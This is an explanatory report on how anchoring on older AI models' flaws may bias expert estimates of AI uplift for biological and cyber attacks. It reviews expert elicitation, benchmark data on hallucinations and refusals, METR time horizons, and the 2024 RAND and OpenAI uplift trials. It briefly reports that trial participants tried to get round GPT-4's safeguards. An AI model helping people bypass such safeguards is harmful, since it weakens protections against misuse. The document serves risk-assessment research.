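# Anchoring on current models' flaws when experts judge future AI uplift

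## Background: asking experts how much AI would help an attacker

An AI model that can explain laboratory methods or write software can also help someone who means harm. Companies deciding whether to release such a model, and governments deciding what to require of them, want to know how much it would help. They call this uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to complete a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Nobody can measure uplift for a model that does not exist yet, so risk assessors ask biologists, security specialists and forecasters to estimate it.

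Most of these experts have used AI models themselves, and many remember one that invented a reference, refused to answer a question or gave an answer a student could have improved. When they picture a later model, they may start from that memory and not adjust far enough away from it. Psychologists call this anchoring. It is fairly hard to prove, because experts can underrate a technology for many other reasons.

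### Why assessors ask experts at all

For most risks, an analyst would begin with the historical record, but bioterrorist attacks have been very rare (Righetti, 2025). In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti tries to turn the results of AI tests into an annual risk of attack. Earlier writers on terrorism risk, whom Righetti cites, concluded that expert judgment is the main way to reduce uncertainty in the field.

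Instead of asking experts, researchers can run an experiment in which they give a model to some volunteers, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do. They cannot ask anyone to carry out an attack, so they have to use harmless stand-in tasks and then argue that the results carry over. Such trials are also slow compared with the pace at which companies release models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts them among the most comprehensive evidence available, but also describes them as expensive, specific to one model and soon obsolete. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that a single trial is evidence about one configuration of model, task and participants, not about AI in general. A regulator who wants to know about next year's model therefore has to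 extrapolate from the trial, usually by relying on somebody's judgment.

Expert elicitation is a procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts where data are scarce, structured to limit bias. Analysts have used it in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. Murray and colleagues, for instance, follow a protocol called IDEA, in which experts estimate alone, discuss, and then estimate again. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 specialists and observed that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no prior data to calibrate on. Few people know both the dangerous field and AI. A virologist may have little direct evidence about AI beyond a few sessions with a chatbot, and will probably give those sessions more weight than they deserve.

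The experts' answers are also hard to check afterwards. Flood forecasters can compare their models with flood records, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes in question have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

### What an uplift question looks like

Assessors usually break an attack into steps and ask about each one. As a harmless example, suppose the task is repairing a stopped mechanical clock and the step is putting the movement back together. The assessor asks a clockmaker to imagine 100 beginners with a free weekend, the internet and a repair manual, and to estimate how many would manage the step, then how many would manage it if they also had a particular AI model. If the clockmaker answers 20 and 50, the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5.

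It helps to compare an estimate with its baseline both as a ratio and as a difference. Righetti's main threshold for concern is a trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology protocol from about 1% to 11%. That is a gain of only ten percentage points, but it multiplies the number of capable people in the group by eleven. When Murray and colleagues tried using language models as stand-ins for experts, they told the models to make both comparisons before settling on each estimate.

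The ratio matters because of how the steps combine. If every step has to succeed, the chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones worked:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If one term rises by a factor of 2.5 and the others stay the same, P also rises by a factor of 2.5. Errors multiply too, so an expert who puts each of four steps at 80% of its correct value ends up with 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the correct figure for the sequence. An expert's errors would partly cancel out if they were independent, but not if they all came from one disappointing experience with one model.

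Some disagreements over uplift are only about what the word means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects several conflicting usages: the research organisation RAND has counted any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied the term to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the concept as not well defined and therefore hard to measure. In practice, the choice of comparison group causes the most trouble. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that people working without AI keep their search engines and documentation, since removing these would make the unaided group look weaker than it is. An expert who imagines that group without these tools will report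 more uplift than one who imagines it with them, even though neither has made a forecasting error.

### Conditional forecasts and superforecasters

"How much will AI help attackers in 2028?" combines the questions of how good models will be by then and how much a model that good would help. A conditional forecast isolates the second question by assuming that a stated event, such as a test score, has occurred. Righetti's headline result is a conditional forecast: if AI passed the laboratory threshold above and could also help design a satisfactory attack plan, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, before any new safeguards. The forecast gives no date for either achievement, so experts can answer the question whether they expect slow or fast progress. Those who think current models are poor are told to suppose a better one.

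Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, often answer alongside the specialists. Righetti had five superforecasters and six subject-matter experts review the risk estimates. The superforecasters' record shows skill at weighing evidence and turning it into numerical estimates, which many biologists have never practised. It is less clear whether this skill carries over to judging AI uplift. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can usefully judge the uplift that a given AI capability provides at one step of a cyberattack.

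### What anchoring is

The standard account of anchoring comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, and because the adjustments "are typically insufficient", different starting points lead to different answers. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

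Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to the case of AI, because the subjects apparently supplied their own anchors instead of getting them from a wheel. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. An expert who recalls how an old model performed and then adds something for progress may be doing much the same. Professional training doesn't reliably prevent these kinds of errors, since Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced researchers make them too when they think intuitively.

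A simple formula captures the idea:

estimate = anchor + k × (correct value − anchor), with k between 0 and 1

The person adjusts fully when k is 1 and not at all when k is 0. In the clockmaker example, if a new model would bring 50 of 100 beginners through the step and the older model the clockmaker remembers would have brought 30, a k of one half gives an estimate of 40. Since 20 would have succeeded without a model, the clockmaker reports an uplift of 20 points when the correct figure is 30.

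Anchoring can also make estimates too high, as when someone starts from an impressive demonstration. Tversky and Kahneman used anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that a long series of likely events will all occur. They argued that people start from the chance of a single event and lower it too little. An expert with a flawed model in mind could therefore underestimate the chance of success at each step of an attack, and still overestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds when asked about it directly.

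### Memorable examples and sound extrapolation

Tversky and Kahneman treated anchoring separately from what they called availability, which is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Their illustration was the driver who sees a car overturned by the roadside and for a while thinks accidents more probable. A vivid blunder by a chatbot could work in this way. The expert recalls it at once, recalls the hundred dull correct answers less readily, and so overrates how often models blunder. That is a mistake about the model the expert has used. Anchoring is a failure to move far enough from that model to the next one, and it can happen to an expert who has kept a perfect tally of the first model's errors. (People also tend to distrust an algorithm once they have watched it err, which is a different effect again.)

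Anchoring is also easy to confuse with ordinary good reasoning, because forecasters are supposed to start from what they have observed. A security specialist might see three successive models fail at a task, note how much each improved on the last, and conclude that the next will probably fail too. That is a proper use of the evidence, even if the next model succeeds. An expert who anchors goes wrong only by adjusting too little from the starting point, and an outsider who sees only the final number cannot tell how the expert arrived at it.

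### Telling anchoring from ordinary error

Suppose the clockmaker says 40 and the true figure turns out to be 50. The clockmaker could have started from 30 and adjusted too little, but could also have had a low opinion of beginners, misread the question or been unlucky. A forecast that proved too low is therefore not evidence of anchoring by itself, because one estimate gives only one equation with two unknowns, the anchor and k.

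Two groups with different anchors change the position. If they answer the same question and would otherwise have given the same answers on average, subtracting one equation from the other gives

estimate₁ − estimate₂ = (1 − k) × (anchor₁ − anchor₂)

The correct value cancels out, so researchers can run this kind of test on a question about 2030 before the answer is known. In the wheel-of-fortune data, the estimates differ by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so k is about 0.64.

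Anchoring would therefore show up as estimates that vary with something that shouldn't matter, such as a figure shown to the experts beforehand. The model an expert happened to use could also be an anchor, but it is harder to judge because experience with a model is also information. Someone who has tried only an old model and guesses low may be reasoning well from less information. Experts who seek out the newest models may also have been more optimistic about AI to begin with. The comparison is much stronger when researchers assign the models at random and then ask everyone a conditional question that describes what the future model can do. A small gap between the groups might still be defensible, since no description covers everything, but a large one would be hard to explain without anchoring.

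Surveys of AI researchers have used random assignment to study the wording of questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), half the respondents said in how many years a task would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within a given number of years. Consistent respondents would describe the same probability curve either way, but the wording changes the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports wording effects in every prediction question in its survey, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the shift at 10 to 15 years for a single definition of advanced AI. These results don't prove that anchoring is the cause, although Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a value stated in a question can serve as an anchor.

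Eleven reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's estimates before giving their own. Their median estimate for the lone-attacker scenario rose from 0.1% a year without AI help to 0.6% with it, not far from Righetti's 0.15% and 1%. The reviewers may have agreed with Righetti, or the draft may have influenced their estimates. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between informing reviewers and anchoring them, and points to a larger survey whose respondents had not seen the figures.

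Murray and colleagues came closer to testing for anchoring. They altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, which the team took as a sign that its review process works. In one case, the team had raised its best guess from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer proposed 60%. The team notes that this is closer to the original, but someone who believed 50% would also have answered 60% if they adjusted only about seven-tenths of the way down from 85%. To tell whether the reviewer believed 60% or was anchored on 85%, the team would have needed other reviewers who saw the unaltered 50%.

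## How flaws seen in one model enter an estimate about a later one

*Anonymous answers*, a set of unsigned interviews from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes the views of more than a dozen biosecurity specialists on ChatGPT and other recent AI systems. The nonprofit published the interviews about a year after holding them. Expert 3 thought the models of the day were not that capable, because anything they could say was already on Google, but added that time could easily prove this wrong. Expert 5 found ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" and saw no threat in it. Expert 4 had seen both terrible and very good answers, but concluded that knowledge barriers would soon fall because the answers were clearly improving.

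These experts may well have agreed about how good the chatbots were but disagreed about how much anyone can learn about the next model from a bad answer by this one. That depends a good deal on the kind of bad answer, because invented facts, refusals and shallow answers have different causes and don't change at the same speed or even in the same direction.

### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The model lacks the answer, which is a limit of capability, but it answers anyway, which can be a product of training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts inside and outside the institute about what still holds AI systems back. According to its summary of the results, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, hallucinations may come from training objectives that reward confident claims, so they do not always reveal a limit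 of capability.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual test from a company that compares AI models, has a separate figure for each failure. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other figure is

hallucination rate = false answers ÷ (false answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is therefore a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, which is easy to forget when the number appears in a headline. In May 2026 the website CodingFleet listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model gave false answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 37% of all questions.

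Google's models improved a great deal on this measure within the year. CodingFleet listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, so it answered about 22% of all questions falsely. Artificial Analysis later gave Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones) of 54. These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% falsely. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer when it didn't know. In October Artificial Analysis had made the test harder by removing questions that models had largely mastered, so the true fall in false answers was, if anything, larger. The lowest hallucination rate for any model on the board fell from 17% in Artificial Analysis' earlier 2026 results to 4%.

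Not every company's models moved this way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a hallucination rate of 48% in June, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes the same test. Its successor, Fable 5.1, has the highest accuracy on the current board, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies false answers to 22% of questions, and so a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. The questions changed between the two results, so the comparison is rough, but Fable 5.1 could apparently answer more questions correctly and was also more likely to give false answers to those it couldn't.

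An invented reference is good evidence that a model lacked a particular fact, but rather poor evidence of how often next year's model will invent references. In 2026, rates on versions of this test ranged from 4% to 94%, the figure arrowtsx.dev gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro. How often a model invents answers affects uplift even between models with equal knowledge, because a beginner who gets no answer can look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident false answer may act on it.

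### Refusals

A model's refusal to answer, whether caused by its safety training or an outside filter, is mostly evidence about company policy. Claude Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on general tests other than *AA-Omniscience*, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that the testing company Vals AI reported it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A virologist who tried it for an afternoon would have learned almost nothing about its knowledge of virology and might have concluded that it was useless.

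That virologist could also have been testing the wrong model. When Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its place, most of them science questions. An expert judging those answers would have been judging Opus 4.8 under Fable 5's name. Vals AI handled this by publishing two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both reasonably describe the product on sale, but neither shows how Fable 5 would have done if it had answered.

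Refusal rates also have no inherent trend. Companies want their models to know more, so knowledge tends to rise from one generation to the next, but a company can tighten a filter one month and loosen it the next. A stronger model may refuse more because its makers worry about what it could do. An expert who has watched refusals increase, and mistakes them for a lack of ability, would conclude that models were getting worse when they were improving.

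An uplift estimate should count refusals if it is meant to cover what an attacker could get from a public product with its safeguards in place, but not if it is meant to cover what the model could do without them. An expert who isn't told which is meant will probably mix the two.

### Shallow answers

A shallow answer is the hardest of the three to interpret, because it may be partly due to how the expert used the model. The expert may have used a free version built on an older or smaller model, typed a single line when the question needed a page of context, or worked without tools for searching and running code. Researchers who test models put a lot of effort into finding the prompts and tools that get a model's best performance, and few biologists have time to do that.

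A model's setup affects its performance even when professionals do the testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old software and the new. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in the old software and 78 in the new, and that of the older GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes and 6.0. The difference in task scores was statistically significant for those two models but not for the other three. METR took this as a sign that the two were somewhat sensitive to the tools and prompts around them. A casual user presumably gets less out of a model than METR's engineers did with either setup.

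The evidence on ordinary users is better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems, all done at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others had the ordinary internet with AI search summaries switched off.

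Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but their interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The accuracy with models was about 3.5 times the accuracy without them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has expert-written questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while virologists without models scored 22%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one long virology task, models made no clear difference (53% with, 58% without), possibly because the researchers had given both groups the key published paper. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

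On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models, and this is the result that bears most on shallow answers. The model scored 49% on a molecular biology test, compared with 25% for the novices, and 61% on a broader test of laboratory knowledge, compared with their 42%. The participants were evidently not getting the best answers the models could give, so anyone who judged the models by those participants' answers would have underrated them badly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was an exception, with assisted novices scoring 28% and the best model alone scoring 21%. But a few participants had found the questions posted online, and the researchers cut that part of the study short.

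The novices' 25% is still the relevant figure for uplift, but the 49% suggests how far it could rise if people got better at using the same models. An expert who remembers shallow answers therefore has to allow for both better models and better users. Models have improved quickly. METR estimates that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could handle tasks of about three and a half minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, could handle tasks of more than five hours.

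### Five correct answers in a row

A worked example helps to show how a flaw turns into an estimate. Suppose that the beginner repairing a clock needs five correct answers from a model, one after another, and notices no mistakes until the clock fails to run. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the chance of five is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

With a newer model that is right 90% of the time, it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

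Accuracy per answer has risen by half, from 60% to 90%, and the chance of getting all five right has risen 7.6-fold, from 7.8% to 59%. People find this hard to judge by feel. An expert who has used the older model and adjusts halfway towards the newer one will put each answer at 75%, which gives a 24% chance of getting all five right, well under half the correct figure. AISI describes the same effect in terms of errors, saying that small ones compound over many steps into large failures.

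The beginner still has to handle the parts. If hands-on skill succeeds only 20% of the time even with perfect advice, the chance of a working clock is about 1.6% with the older model and 12% with the newer one. Success is still 7.6 times as likely with the newer model, but the gain shrinks from 51 percentage points to ten. An expert who sees the newer model answer very well and overlooks the beginner's limited hands-on skill will estimate 59%, about five times too high.

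The same expert can make both mistakes, and the errors can cancel out. Someone who puts the five answers at 24% and hands-on skill at 50% arrives at 12%, which happens to be correct. An accurate total therefore doesn't prove that the expert judged the model well. Asking about advice and hands-on skill separately would expose both errors.

A score of 90% is realistic on easy questions, where the best models already exceed it. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. Models do less well on hard questions, as the accuracy figures on AA-Omniscience show.

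The example also rests on two assumptions that deserve some suspicion. One is that the five answers fail independently. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task are not the same as five different questions, but the pattern does suggest that errors could cluster by subject. Imagine that the clock is equally likely to be a type the model knows thoroughly, a type it knows nothing about, or a type on which it gets each answer right half the time. Its average accuracy is then 50%, and independence would give a 3% chance of five correct answers. The actual chance is

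1/3 + (1/3 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 34%

In the extreme case, where a model gets either all five right or all five wrong, the older model in the clock example would succeed 60% of the time and the newer one 90%, which is only 1.5 times as often.

The other assumption is that errors go unnoticed. If the beginner catches half of the wrong answers and then finds the right ones, the older model's 60% becomes 80% per answer and the newer model's 90% becomes 95%. The chances of getting all five right are then 33% and 77%, so the newer model is 2.4 times as good. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 83% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and major corrections were more common in their answers than in those of participants without models. Yet when participants with models reported complete confidence, they scored only about 45%. They missed many errors, though surely not all.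 Clustering and checking both narrow the gap between the two models, so 7.6 is a high estimate of what the better model would add.

### The arithmetic of version lag

Version lag is the time between the release of the model an expert has in mind and the date the question is about. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, a picture that is L months old is too low by a factor of

2^(L/d)

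With a four-month doubling time, a lag of 12 months means three doublings, a factor of 8. The lag is often longer than the expert realises. Someone who last used a chatbot six months ago, in a free version that was already six months old, starts with a lag of 12 months. A question about next year adds another 12 months, which raises the factor to 64.

Most experts do adjust for progress, so the factor is better understood as the size of the adjustment they need to make. An expert who allows for three of the six doublings in the last example multiplies the old figure by 8 and still ends up 8 times too low. This is the anchoring formula again, with k equal to one half and the measure on a logarithmic scale.

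METR's estimates of d, the doubling time, have come down. Its original series, covering 2019 to 2025, doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 89 days when fitted from 2024 onwards, and by October the figure since 2023 was 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At 129 days, an estimate based on models from a year earlier is about 7 times too low. The 95% interval of 104 to 158 days gives a factor of 5 to 11. AISI's summary still used the seven-month figure, which gives a factor below 4, to extrapolate to month-long tasks by 2030.

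Up-to-date knowledge of AI models does not help much if the assumed rate of progress is wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had happened in under two months. The estimate for the new model was very noisy, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so part of the jump may have been luck. Cotra knew the newest models as well as almost anyone, so outdated knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the low forecast.

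The lag formula needs only the doubling time, which seems to be the more reliable part of METR's results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

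A model that can handle tasks eight times longer doesn't necessarily provide eight times more uplift. If an expert could settle the beginner's questions about the clock in ten minutes, a model that could handle two-hour tasks was probably good enough already, and the beginner gains almost nothing from one that can handle 16-hour tasks. If the repair needs a plan that would take an expert ten hours to work out, the same improvement could turn a nearly useless model into a helpful one. In either case, the hands-on step limits how much the model can help.

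The same multiple of task length can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR warns that time horizons vary greatly between fields. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to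 be illegitimate, which somewhat inflates results at the top of the range.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's task-length trend with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An expert who used the extrapolations to estimate practical help could overestimate it by more than someone relying on a year-old picture of AI would underestimate it.

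### Limits that may last

Some of the sceptics in the 80,000 Hours interviews gave arguments that didn't depend on a chatbot's mistakes. Expert 5 held that complex laboratory work is very hard to learn from a language model, which would be just as true of a model that never made an error. Expert 5 was not sceptical about AI in general, and took specialised tools for biological design seriously. Expert 3 suspected that biology is too messy for machine learning to master as it had mastered chess. Expert 9 had heard for 20 years that each new technology would make everyone capable of bioterrorism, and was in effect applying a base rate. These arguments may be wrong, but a better chatbot wouldn't refute them, and it would be unfair to call them anchoring.

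There is support for the idea that some weaknesses persist across generations of models. AISI lists work whose results are hard to check, such as strategic decisions whose effects take a long time to appear. Developers can train a model in mathematics or coding by rewarding answers that a computer can verify, but they have no such signal for judgment. AISI's experts also pointed to messy settings, citing an experiment in which a Claude model ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. Some of them thought that models would need to keep learning on the job.

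Results from late 2026 fit this picture fairly well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even as their coding kept improving exponentially. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

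How far this carries over to biology is uncertain. Troubleshooting questions have definite answers, and models do well on them. Bench work, however, involves slow feedback and physical skill, and in one laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices got less practical help than experts had forecast. But none of the late-2026 tests covered biology, and a model can fall short of the standard expected of an employee and still greatly help a beginner who had nothing better.

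An expert who relies on one of these limits can still say what evidence would count against it. For work that computers can't grade, AISI suggests watching for an AI to be officially judged the winner of a competition such as an essay prize. Likewise, before giving an estimate, a biologist who expects bench work to remain the obstacle could name the trial result that would raise the estimate.

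## Evaluators' verdicts on biological uplift, 2023 to 2026

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which people planned a biological attack, or parts of one, some with the help of a language model and others with only the internet. Neither organisation found a statistically significant difference between the groups. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its products as potentially dangerous in biology, Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on its newest model, and two RAND researchers had argued that models already on sale could guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The models had improved a great deal, but the companies had also started to ask a different question, which makes the reversal look larger than it was.

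### Trials of the models of 2023

RAND's trial was the more elaborate of the two. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe how 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from summer 2023, whose names the researchers withheld. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Nobody did any laboratory work. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the two kinds of score:

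viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scored 5 on one and 1 on the other therefore got 2.2, less than a plan that scored 3 on both.

The teams with models averaged 3.30 and the teams without them 3.52. Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.64), and no plan came close to being workable. Scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, and differences between teams mattered far more than access to a model. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to searching the internet, so the result partly reflected the effect of safety filters. The other answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One of its teams reported getting the information it needed from the model, yet that team's plan scored the lowest of the 12, which suggests that users' impressions of a model were a poor guide to how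 much it had helped them.

With so few teams, the trial could detect only a large effect. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain of half a point, or about 14% of the internet-only average. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this and limited their conclusion to models available in summer 2023. They added that they had not measured how far such planning lay beyond those models, so the next generation might or might not be capable of it.

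OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and narrower tasks. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered five written research questions in sessions of up to five hours, and half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although according to a footnote, total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone.

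The biologists appear to have gained more than the students, but they had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The effect of expertise therefore can't be separated from the effect of refusals in these results. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that future systems might offer attackers sizeable benefits.

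### How the findings lost their date

Both organisations had tied their findings to particular models, and some later readers also limited the findings to those models. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides for California legislators, MIT biologist Esvelt (2025) granted that small uplift was "(arguably) true" in early 2024, but treated this as a finding about the past. Esvelt also pointed out that OpenAI's trial had not shown the two groups to be equivalent.

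Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) were less careful with the word "current". In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, they reviewed the published evidence in December 2024 and concluded that access to information through current, publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, compared with access to the internet. Their evidence was four studies. One, of students using chatbots in 2023, had no internet-only group. The others were RAND's trial, OpenAI's trial and Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, in which the company reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was significant. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the newest model in the evidence and was nine months old by then. The rest dated from 2023. A reader in December 2024 would have taken "current" to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which none of the four studies had tested.

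The final version of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June 2025 with the same sentence about current models. By then Claude 3 was 15 months old and the models RAND had tested were about two years old. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues discussed two newer systems, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's deep research, and quoted OpenAI's judgment that deep research could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. But they listed this under other possible risks and did not change their conclusion about access to information. They also summarised every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase in risk, although RAND had found a slight decrease.

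The review is more cautious than that makes it sound. Peppin and colleagues disclaimed any conclusion about future models and called it irresponsible to dismiss the risk. Much of their argument concerned laboratories, materials and practical skill, which a better chatbot would not supply. They could also review only the trials that existed. Still, it was inaccurate to call the models "current", since they dated from 2023 and early 2024.

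The dates shifted further as others cited this work. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk "at this time". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) dates this conclusion "as of late 2024", most of a year later, perhaps because the same sentence also cites Peppin and colleagues.

At a Washington roundtable in June 2025, one participant complained that the research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022 (GPT-4, released in March 2023, roughly fits). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports the complaint and reprints a background paper written for the event, which describes RAND's result as a finding about "today's LLMs". The paper's author worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns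 on the dangers of AI and had no obvious reason to play them down. Like Peppin and colleagues, the author knew of newer systems, and noted that OpenAI had since rated its o3 model a medium risk in this area. The author also warned that future models might be different, but still called AI's help "currently marginal", though changing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that assessments of this kind can be obsolete within months of publication.

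### The reversals of 2025

The table counts the calendar months between each body's last reassuring verdict and its first worried one.

| Who | Reassuring verdict | Worried verdict | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND researchers | January 2024: no significant uplift (two models from summer 2023) | June 2025: models can guide motivated users (three models from 2024) | 17 |
| OpenAI | January 2024: at most mild uplift (GPT-4) | July 2025: "High" capability in biology (ChatGPT Agent) | 18 |
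| Anthropic | February 2025: stronger protections not required (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | May 2025: need for them not ruled out (Claude Opus 4) | 3 |

Anthropic's interval is short because the company assesses each major model as it comes out. It would be 14 months if counted from the "minor uplift" Anthropic reported for Claude 3. Anthropic's rules require stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below, but warned at the time that its next models might not be. It announced the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it kept open the option of removing the protections later.

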